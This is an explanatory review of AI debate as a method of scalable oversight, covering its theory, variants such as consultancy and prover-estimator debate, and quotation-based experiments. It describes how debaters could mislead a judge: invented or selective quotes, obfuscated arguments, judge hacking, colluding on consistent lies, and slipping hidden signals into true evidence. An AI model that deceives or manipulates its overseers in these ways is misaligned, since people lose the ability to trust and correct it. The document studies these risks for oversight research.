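# AI debate as a way to catch errors: exact quotation, self-criticism and stated confidence

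## How AI debate is supposed to help a judge find errors

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a judge, who may know far less than either, reads the arguments and decides. The method addresses what researchers call the problem of scalable oversight: as AI systems improve, people increasingly have to accept or reject answers they could not have produced themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Assessing such a project takes some human judgment, yet even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly. Julian Michael, a computer scientist who has run debate experiments, described the problem in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise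 a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They began by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. The easiest are tasks that a person can demonstrate, so that an AI system can learn by imitation. Harder tasks are ones that a person cannot perform but can still judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On still harder tasks, an answer can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice unaided. A second system could point those flaws out, but its objections may have flaws of their own, which would need pointing out in turn, and so on. Debate is a way to supervise AI systems on these hardest tasks.

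In AI debate, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the debater who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, and the verdict serves as the reward in training. The method depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who makes a false statement will usually lose to an opponent who exposes it, so honesty becomes the best way to win. Irving and colleagues expected that after training, a user could take the opening answer and skip the debate.

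Suppose a firm wants to know whether it can leave a 200-page warehouse lease early without paying a fee. The first debater says it can, citing clause 14, which lets the tenant leave with sixty days' notice. The second objects that Schedule 3 adds a fee of six months' rent to any exit in the first five years, and that the lease is in its third. The first replies that Schedule 3 covers only the office floor. The second quotes the schedule's opening line, which applies it to the whole site. The judge, a manager with no legal training, now only has to read that line and check when the lease began. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes the same point that an AI system trained to look for flaws in a contract can show one in a few lines of the text.

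A debate stays short because it follows one line of argument. A full case for or against the answer would include every point and counterpoint, far too many for the judge to read. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first debater would lose by switching to Hawaii at this point, because the switch would concede the argument about Alaska. A single line of argument is informative only if both debaters are strong enough to pick the best available reply at each step.

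Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels as the judge. Two search programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, which is some evidence for making debaters commit to a claim before they argue. Because the judge was not a person and the debaters did not use language, the experiment tests the selection of evidence but does not show whether people can follow an argument.

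Irving and colleagues raised that doubt in the proposal itself. People may hold on to a false statement because it fits what they already believe, or get lost in a technical dispute. Irving and colleagues imagined two debaters narrowing a proof of several thousand pages down to a single inference, which the judge must check without knowing what most of its terms mean. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that a debating system may reach the right answer through pattern recognition that it cannot put into words. If a wrong answer is easier to defend, training on debate could push the system towards it.

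### Judges, consultants and hidden sources

Here, a debater is an AI system that argues to a judge about whether an answer is right, although people played this role in some early experiments. The judge is the person or weaker AI system that reads the arguments and decides. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as stand-ins for human judges, partly to save money and time, and most recent experiments do the same. The results of these experiments show how certain models respond to arguments, and people may respond differently.

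To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced a comparison condition called consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, the judge can ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. In their experiment, the expert had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model based on people's ratings of answers. When raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that method can teach a model to sound truthful without being so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

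Consultancy, however, is an easy baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time will mislead the judge more often than a model that picks its own side. They therefore also ran open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Their AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen rightly or wrongly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the opponent agree with the answer if it found no fault. Neither condition forces a model to argue for something false, so the comparison isolates what a critic adds.

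Many experiments also need to make the debaters better informed than the judge. In a hidden-source setting, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and the judge sees only the passages they reveal. The manager who has not read the lease is in this position. Irving and colleagues suggested this setup in 2018 as a substitute for greater intelligence, with debaters who know more than the judge but don't reason better. The substitute is imperfect because a debater may help merely by finding the right passage, whereas a person supervising a much stronger system would also face gaps in reasoning and skill. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in reading-comprehension tests shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from retrieval.

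### Debate that ends in a vote

The phrase "multi-agent debate" often refers to a different method. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree on one. This method doesn't require a judge, and later versions usually finish with a majority vote.

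In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much the discussion contributes by giving seven benchmarks to five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single copy averaged 72.1% and the best discussion format reached 73.8%, but the five copies scored 76.9% when they voted on their first answers without any discussion. The ordering was the same with a second small model. Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent moves towards the answers it sees around it, so individual beliefs shift but the average belief in the correct answer does not change. The explanation depends on the model's assumptions, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets it beside a rival account with a proof that discussion beats voting under certain conditions. These results concern systems that pool their answers, so they do not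 settle whether an argument between two systems helps a third party who must decide.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sorts debate designs by what the debaters are trying to do. In competitive debate, each side tries to win over the judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the systems revise their answers towards agreement. Chen and colleagues propose collaborative debate, in which the sides still defend different answers but are told to supply missing evidence and accept valid points from the other side. In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned against a related idea, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the debaters could collude on a consistent set of lies. Chen and colleagues' experiments do not test that warning, because it applies to training and they changed only the instructions given to models that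 were already trained.

### Three rules for debaters

In transcripts of competitive debates, Chen and colleagues found debaters misstating the task's requirements and making weak claims with great certainty. This behaviour directly challenges the claim that lies are hard to sustain, and three rules are meant to limit it.

- **Exact quotation** makes debaters support claims about a source with verified quotes, passages that software has matched word for word against the text, and its target is invented evidence.
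- **Self-audit** makes each debater name one way in which its own argument could be wrong, so that it cannot keep every weakness from the judge.
- **Stated confidence** makes each debater put a probability on its answer being right, which should help the judge to discount misplaced certainty.

Chen and colleagues combine exact quotation, self-criticism and stated confidence in their collaborative protocol. Quotation and stated confidence have clear roots in the original 2018 proposal, in which Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works only if the material a debater reveals "cannot be a lie". They also suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument adds up many pieces of weak evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Self-criticism has less precedent in the proposal. A debater can admit ignorance and argue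 that it is justified, but the search for flaws is left to the opponent, who has an incentive to find them.

Each rule also leaves a gap. In the lease dispute, exact quotation would stop a debater from making up a Schedule 3, but the first debater could still quote clause 14 accurately and leave the schedule out. In a self-audit, a debater might mention a trivial weakness instead of the serious one. If a debater reports 95% confidence in everything, the judge can't tell which claims are more doubtful. Experiments are needed to find out whether the rules help despite these gaps.

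### What counts as catching an error

Debate experiments define accuracy in different ways. In some, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is right, so random guessing scores 50%. In others, the judge sees one answer and must flag it if it is wrong. A harder test requires the judge to find the actual error. For example, the manager might reject the advice to leave the lease for free because they mistakenly believe the notice period is ninety days. That verdict would count as correct even though the manager still didn't know about Schedule 3.

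Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight research has mostly scored judges on their verdicts, and has much less often checked whether they identify the real problem. Without that check, they argue, it is hard to be confident that a method will work on new cases. A judge may have picked up a rule of thumb that works on easy questions and fails on hard ones. Even recent training work scores only the verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge that rules on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

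A model can also locate the relevant sentence but misjudge whether it contains an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models, without debate, on pairs of clinical notes of which only one contained an error. On one of the datasets, the evidence that the models cited from the faulty note overlapped with the erroneous sentence 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random selection. Yet the models often called both notes faulty, and in 38% of those failed pairs, on average, they had attended to the relevant sentence in both notes.

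The usual measures of flagging start from precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain an error, and recall is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags. Suppose 60 of 100 responses contain errors, and the judge flags 50 responses, 45 of them faulty. Precision is then 45/50, or 0.90, and recall is 45/60, or 0.75. The judge has raised 5 false alarms and missed 15 faulty responses.

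The F-scores combine precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, the formula gives F1, which weights missed errors and false alarms equally and is 0.82 here. With β = 2, it gives F2, which weights missed errors four times as heavily as false alarms. F2 is lower here, at 0.78, because this judge has more missed errors than false alarms. Chen and colleagues use F2 because the purpose of error detection is to catch all the errors.

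Macro-F1 also gives credit for recognising correct responses. The judge passed 50 responses, including 35 of the 40 correct ones. Treating "correct" as the category to detect gives a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.875 and an F1 of 0.78. The macro-F1 is the plain average of 0.82 and 0.78, which is 0.80. Comparing two other judges on the same 100 responses shows how much the choice of measure matters.

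| Judge | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the example | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Judge who flags more readily | 72 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Judge who flags everything | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The judge who flags everything gets the best F2 without exercising any judgment, so a high F2 means little unless precision is also reasonable. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because plain accuracy can reward a judge who leans towards one verdict, and consultancy tends to make judges agree with whatever answer they are shown. They also use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge accepts, whereas in error detection the term normally means a correct answer that the judge flags. Calling the first a "missed error" and the second a "false alarm"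 avoids the confusion. Elasky and colleagues consider missed errors worse in training because they reward a model for flawed work, while false alarms only withhold a reward the model had earned.

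## What theory says about when debaters' statements inform a judge

The case for AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computing they take, supports this claim. Under its assumptions, a weak judge can settle extremely hard questions by watching two strong debaters. But in game theory, a judge may learn nothing from debaters who only want to win and face no penalty for what they say. The two results rest on different assumptions about what the judge lacks and can check.

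### The refutation claim as a theorem

Irving and colleagues stated the claim mathematically by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a question and some statements and returns "true" or "false". H has to be fast, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, but the debaters can compute anything. Under these assumptions, each extra turn widens the class of questions that H can settle.

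| What H reads | Formula | Questions H can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question q alone | H(q) | P: a fast algorithm can find the answer |
| One supporting statement x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: a fast algorithm can check the answer once it has a proof |
| A statement x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level harder |
| A number of turns that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE: a computer with limited memory can find the answer, however long it takes |

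The third formula reads "there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H returns true". The proof for the last row uses the textbook result that every PSPACE question can be written as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for every" that ends in a fast check. The first debater chooses a value for each "there is", the second chooses one for each "for every", and the judge runs the final check. The first debater can then force a win exactly when the whole chain is true.

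Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000. The true count is 168, but Alice, the first debater, says 170. She must also give the count up to 500. If she gives the true figure of 95, she implies that the upper half contains 75 primes. It contains only 73, so her opponent, Bob, picks that half. Alice then splits that range, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and after about ten rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had started with 168, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

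However, Bob can only know which half is false if he can count the primes himself, and for very large ranges no known method can do this in a reasonable time. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. For this reason, Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning, rather than on the theorem's apparent implication that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may never find it. In Irving and colleagues' other main analogy, a novice judges two Go experts by watching them play. This analogy also applies narrowly, because few problems come in the form of a two-player game with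 a clear winner, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes.

### When statements cost nothing

Chen and colleagues start from a judge who weighs evidence perfectly. The question has two possible answers: Y = 1 if, say, a piece of advice contains an error, and Y = 0 if it does not. Before the debate, the judge has the debaters' first answers and reasons, written X₀. Each debater then sends a message, m_A or m_B, and the judge adds up the evidence on a logarithmic scale:

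Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B, where l_i = log [ P(m_i given Y = 1 and X₀) / P(m_i given Y = 0 and X₀) ]

Here Λ₀ is the log-odds of an error before the debate. Each l_i is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the debater was to send that message if there is an error and if there is none. The judge concludes there is an error when Λ is above zero.

Take the manager with the warehouse lease, and suppose they start out 60% sure that the advice to leave for free is wrong, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The critic sends a message that is four times as likely if the advice is wrong. The defender sends one that is 1.5 times as likely if the advice is right. The odds become 1.5 × 4 ÷ 1.5, or 4 to 1, and the manager is now 80% sure. If the critic would have sent the same message either way, though, its likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The manager has then learned nothing from it, however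 forceful it was. (Adding the two terms treats the messages as separate evidence, a simplification, since debaters reply to each other.)

Chen and colleagues define R(Z) as the lowest error rate a judge can reach with information Z, so R(X₀) is the lowest error rate without a debate. They compare three kinds of debate by their error rates V.

In competitive debate, each debater cares only about winning the verdict. Chen and colleagues prove that V_cop = R(X₀), where V_cop is the best judge's error rate when the debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the judge. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on by changing its own. The judge can always achieve R(X₀) by ignoring the debate, but cannot count on doing better. The debaters can make the same statements whether the advice is right or wrong, and the verdict depends only on what the judge reads.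 So whatever rule the judge follows, there is an equilibrium in which the debaters argue in exactly the same way in both cases, and their messages carry no information. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is a familiar feature of cheap talk, the game of costless messages that Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982.

In consensus-seeking debate, the judge sees only Φ(M), the part of the transcript M on which the systems agree. The second proposition is R(X₀, Φ(M)) ≥ R(X₀, M). A judge with the full transcript could ignore the disputed passages, so including them can do no harm, but removing them does harm if they would sometimes have reversed the verdict.

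In collaborative debate, the model pays each debater for the information its message adds about Y. The third proposition is V_col ≤ R(X₀), again because the judge can ignore the debate, and Chen and colleagues add that the judge does strictly better whenever the messages carry any information. Together the propositions give their ranking:

V_col ≤ V_cos ≤ R(X₀) = V_cop

The cheap-talk result and the complexity theorem are compatible because they concern different kinds of ignorance. A judge who weighs evidence perfectly has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the available evidence. Such a judge would know the number of primes up to 1,000 without help, so no debate about it could be useful. Real judges have limited time and skill, and a debater can help them by pointing to the one step worth checking, even if the judge could in principle have found it alone. The cheap-talk result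 matters most when the judge needs a fact they cannot see.

### How well the ranking holds up

The ranking compares competitive debate at its worst equilibrium with the other two at their best. Chen and colleagues call their first proposition a worst-case statement. Competitive debate helped in some experiments, which they explain by saying that those debaters reached an informative equilibrium.

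Comparing the protocols on equal terms changes the middle of the ranking. Consensus-seeking debaters get their full payoff whenever they agree, so agreeing on the right answer and always announcing "no error" are both equilibria. Consensus-seeking debate is therefore no better than competitive debate in its worst equilibrium, but in its best it can be as good as collaborative debate if the debaters know the answer.

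Competitive debate gains less from equal treatment. Suppose both debaters know the right answer and can say anything. For any given judge, they play the same zero-sum game whichever answer is right. A zero-sum game has only one value, so the first debater must win equally often in both cases, at every equilibrium. Within the model, competitive debate can inform the judge only if the debaters know different things, they play imperfectly, or the facts limit what they can say. The last condition holds in experiments that let debaters show the judge passages from a source otherwise hidden from the judge. This may explain the good results in those experiments better than a lucky choice of equilibrium does.

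Collaborative debate still ranks highest mainly because the model assumes that its debaters want to inform the judge. Telling a trained system to collaborate may change what it writes without giving it that goal. The goal is also not quite the same as honesty, because a debater who reliably says the opposite of the truth informs the judge as much as one who reliably tells the truth, provided the judge knows to reverse the message.

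The proofs also have two gaps. First, information improves a judge's accuracy only if it sometimes changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues include this condition in their proposition on consensus-seeking debate but omit it from the one on collaborative debate, so the latter's claim of a strict gain is too strong. For example, a judge might be 90% sure of an error and receive a message that raises this to 95% two-thirds of the time and lowers it to 80% otherwise. The message is informative, but the judge decides there is an error either way and is still wrong 10% of the time. Second, the step V_col ≤ V_cos compares a full transcript with a filtered version of it, whereas debaters with different goals would write different transcripts. The propositions are still sound grounds for being wary of statements that carry no penalty and for keeping disagreements visible, but they do not establish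 that telling debaters to collaborate will help a judge.

### What a checkable quotation changes

The babbling argument applies only if debaters can make the same statements whether the answer is right or wrong. Verified quotes remove that condition, because a debater can quote Schedule 3 only if the lease contains it. The debate becomes what economists call a disclosure game, in which the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

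Suppose there is a 40% chance that the lease contains a passage imposing an exit fee, and that this passage would settle whether the tenant owes one. One debater always argues that the tenant can leave for free, and the other always argues that a fee is due. The manager knows the 40% figure but cannot read the lease.

| Who speaks | What they can show | Manager's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | Nothing, only assertions | 40% |
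| Only the debater for a free exit | Verified quotes | 40% |
| Only the debater for a fee | Verified quotes | 0% |
| Both debaters | Verified quotes | 0% |
| Both, but the debater for a fee finds an existing passage only 75% of the time | Verified quotes | 10% |

With assertions alone, one debater always says there is a fee passage and the other always denies it, so the manager still puts the chance of a fee at 40% and accepts the free exit. Verified quotes don't help when only the debater arguing for a free exit speaks, since that debater can quote the notice clause in either case and will never mention the fee. When the debater arguing for a fee speaks, a quote shows that there is a fee, and the lack of one shows that there isn't. Drawing the second conclusion takes some sophistication, and a manager who simply believed a lone debater's unsupported claim of a fee would be wrong 60% of the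 time.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when that information is verifiable. The paper finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences, like the manager who can draw the right conclusion from a lone debater's silence. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the lease debate, the manager need not know in advance which side a decisive passage would favour, because that side has a reason to show it. Each side also has a reason to point out when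 the other makes a claim without a quote.

The last row of the table, where the debater arguing that there is a fee misses a quarter of the passages that exist, is closer to practice. Hearing no quote is then weaker evidence against a fee, and the manager should still put the chance of one at 14%. The value of verified quotes therefore depends on how well the opponent searches. It also depends on whether the judge understands the passage, which text-matching software cannot ensure.

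Most disputes depend on many passages, but a debate has room for only a few. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) analysed such a case in *Debates and Decisions*. Five equally important facts each favour one of two outcomes, and a listener wants the outcome that most of them favour. The debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but the listener can hear only two arguments. If a single debater speaks and any two favourable facts are enough to win, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. Glazer and Rubinstein cut this to four by changing only how the listener interprets the arguments. The listener divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts the debater's case only if both arguments come from the same group. A debater with three favourable facts can always meet that test, while one with two usually can't.

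Letting both debaters speak at once produces at least five mistakes, more than hearing only one of them. The best rules have one debater argue and the other reply, and under those rules the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people already reason this way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, in which an opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. Given equally good reports for Wednesday and Thursday, 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Citing a more distant day may suggest that the debater had no good report for a closer one. A judge who only counts true quotes would miss such clues about what a debater left out.

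Of the three rules for debaters, only exact quotation makes what they can say depend on the facts. In Chen and colleagues' model, self-audits are meant to approximate the assumption that debaters are honest, and stated confidence is meant to help the judge estimate each message's likelihood ratio. But both are themselves statements by the debaters, so the babbling argument applies to them unless something penalizes inaccuracy.

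### Arguments too large to check

In the lease example, the opponent's task is to find one passage, but in some arguments neither side can find the flaw, even though both know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it emerged in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor of x. The opponent has run the fast test and knows that at least one of these claims about the ranges is false, but cannot tell which to challenge.

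One possible solution is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under a protocol of this type, the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But the written arguments can be long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, for a change to a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

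Their own answer is prover-estimator debate, which keeps the argument short by giving the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator puts probabilities on the sub-claims.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability looks wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. This sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round.
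5. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining sub-claim.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly named the error's direction. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against the human judgment. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. An estimator that has been wrong must either contradict itself at some point or be checked against the human judgment. Later rewards are larger so that the prover still gains from catching the error late.

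The estimator can do well without finding the flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Under the older rules, an opponent guessing at random would have missed the false sub-claim nine times in ten and lost. Stated probabilities have consequences here because the other side gains by correcting them, whereas a debater who merely tells a judge how confident it is faces no such pressure.

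The main theorem has two parts. First, with d levels of splitting and a sensitivity limit ρ, an honest prover who can answer all its sub-claims has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Second, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but the amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is more than a billion, so q must stay small. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.

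The limit ρ restricts the arguments an honest prover can use. If every sub-claim's probability is off by at most ε, the chance that the overall conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. A conclusion backed by two-thirds of the studies in a field satisfies the condition with ρ = 4. A proof that fails if any one of its thousand steps fails has ρ = 1,000. When an honest prover has only fragile arguments like this proof, the protocol rejects a correct answer because it cannot distinguish them from unsound ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of this limit in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

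*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces the average-case guarantee with one that holds for each question. The critic, Bob, can now either show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single sub-claims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when a majority do not. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random choice among those she cites has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of these. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her claim, a single false one could reverse the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

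One run of this debate over d levels catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 sub-claims per level, three levels and ρ = 4, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. One debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the false answer, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

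This leaves out claims like the one about the lease. "No passage in these 200 pages imposes a fee" is true only if it holds for every page, so the argument for it is as fragile as possible, with ρ = 200. Neither protocol can support such a claim efficiently. The manager can safely rely on the opponent's silence only because a capable opponent can search 200 pages. The manager would have much less reason to rely on it if the claim covered every contract a large company has signed, or every line of a large program.

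### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

All of these theorems assume that the final human judgment is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as correct by definition, whereas a person reviewing a real answer can make mistakes when checking it. The paper models a reviewer who questions a single AI system, without an opponent, and accepts its claim after enough passed checks. If limits are known for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake, the reviewer can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below any chosen level by requiring enough checks. But extra checks can also lead the reviewer to reject true claims. If there is a 95% chance in each round that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls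 to 60% after ten rounds. The model takes the human error rates as given, and the accompanying simulations used AI systems in both roles, so they do not show what those rates are for people.

Careless mistakes tend to cancel out when several judges decide or one judge decides repeatedly, but systematic errors don't, and a debater can learn to exploit them. In the log-likelihood model, suppose the manager thinks there is a 40% chance of a fee and the critic insists very confidently that there is one. If the critic always sounds that confident, the tone is not evidence of a fee. A manager who treats it as multiplying the odds of a fee by four moves from 40% to 73% and reverses a verdict that was probably right. The proposition that competitive debate is no worse than no debate assumes the judge never makes this mistake. Chen and colleagues accept that real judges can do worse with a competitive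 debate than without one.

Winning this way is judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems could learn to exploit the preconceptions and gut feelings that shape human verdicts. One possible defence is to let the critic overrule the judge on a small share of questions, so that a claim survives only if its support could withstand that many mistakes. But it is hard to decide which questions to count, because a judge may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions and trained debaters may steer every debate towards that 1%.

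### True statements that serve another purpose

Even when a judge makes no mistakes and reaches the right verdict, a debater may have chosen what the judge comes to believe about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this wins. Many sets of true evidence would support that verdict, but the debater picks the one that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, although the judge never asked about the cause.

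Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a form of doubly-efficient debate. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the opponent can challenge any report that is off by more than a set margin. The first debater shifts every report slightly, up or down depending on a hidden fact. If the shift Δ is small enough, the debater's chance of winning barely changes. But the information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T over T rounds, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of the fact. Longer debates are meant to allow closer scrutiny, but here they also give the debater more chances to signal the hidden fact.

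A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Averaging cancels random errors but preserves a constant shift, so a window of 100 rounds can expose shifts about ten times smaller than a single-round check can. For shifts above the new threshold, the biased debater wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased debater defending a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The verifier must do more work, and shifts below the threshold still go unnoticed.

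The theorems measure how much information about the hidden fact the transcript contains, not whether a judge notices that information or is misled by it. They therefore show that debaters have an opportunity to manipulate the judge, but not how well the manipulation would work on people. The remedy also requires numbers to average, so it does not apply to a choice among true quotations. Competition between the debaters does not correct the problem either. In the bridge debate, the opponent wants the judge to believe that the bridge is safe and has little to gain from disputing what damaged it.

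## Experiments in which the judge sees the source only through quotations

Verified quotes should help a judge because debaters can leave evidence out but cannot invent it. Researchers have tested this mainly in hidden-source settings, where the judge sees only the passages that debaters reveal. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. General knowledge is little help with such stories, so the judge must rely on the debaters. The researchers reduced each question's four options to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

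### What a matching quotation proves

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a typical version of the quotation rule:

1. A debater writes an argument and puts markers around any words it presents as a quotation.
2. Software strips punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for the same run of words.
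3. If the software finds the words, it labels the quotation verified. If it doesn't, it labels the quotation unverified. Words without markers get no label.
4. The judge reads the argument with its labels, under instructions to trust only verified quotes. The opponent sees the labels too, and can point out that a claim has no quote behind it.

A match proves only that those words occur in the source in that order. In the lease dispute, suppose clause 14 reads: "The tenant may end this lease on sixty days' notice, subject to Schedule 3." The debater arguing for a free exit could quote everything before the comma, and the software would verify it. A match also doesn't show that a passage is typical of the document or relevant to the question. In a story, a verified line of dialogue shows only that a character said it, not that it was true. Kenton and colleagues asked their debaters for "passages"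 because models that were asked for "quotes" often picked dialogue instead of text that supported their answer.

The unverified label is also limited, because a debater who miscopies one word of a real passage gets the same label as one who invents a passage. To count invented quotes, Khan and colleagues looked for quotes of more than seven words that had no overlap with the story's wording. Weaker debaters produced more invented quotes, and stronger debaters used longer verified quotes.

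### True pixels and story excerpts

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an early test of evidence that debaters can select but not forge, using pixels instead of quotes. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four pixels of each image. It identified 48.2% of digits when the pixels were random. When debaters chose the pixels and named their digits in advance, the honest side won 85.2% of the time. To win on an image, the honest side had to beat all nine possible false digits, so the gain did not come simply from narrowing ten options to two.

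Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, by revealing pixels that both shapes share. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause was a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. One blank pixel where an 8 should have a stroke would have exposed the lie. Quotations have a similar limit, because a quoted passage can rarely show that something is missing from the text.

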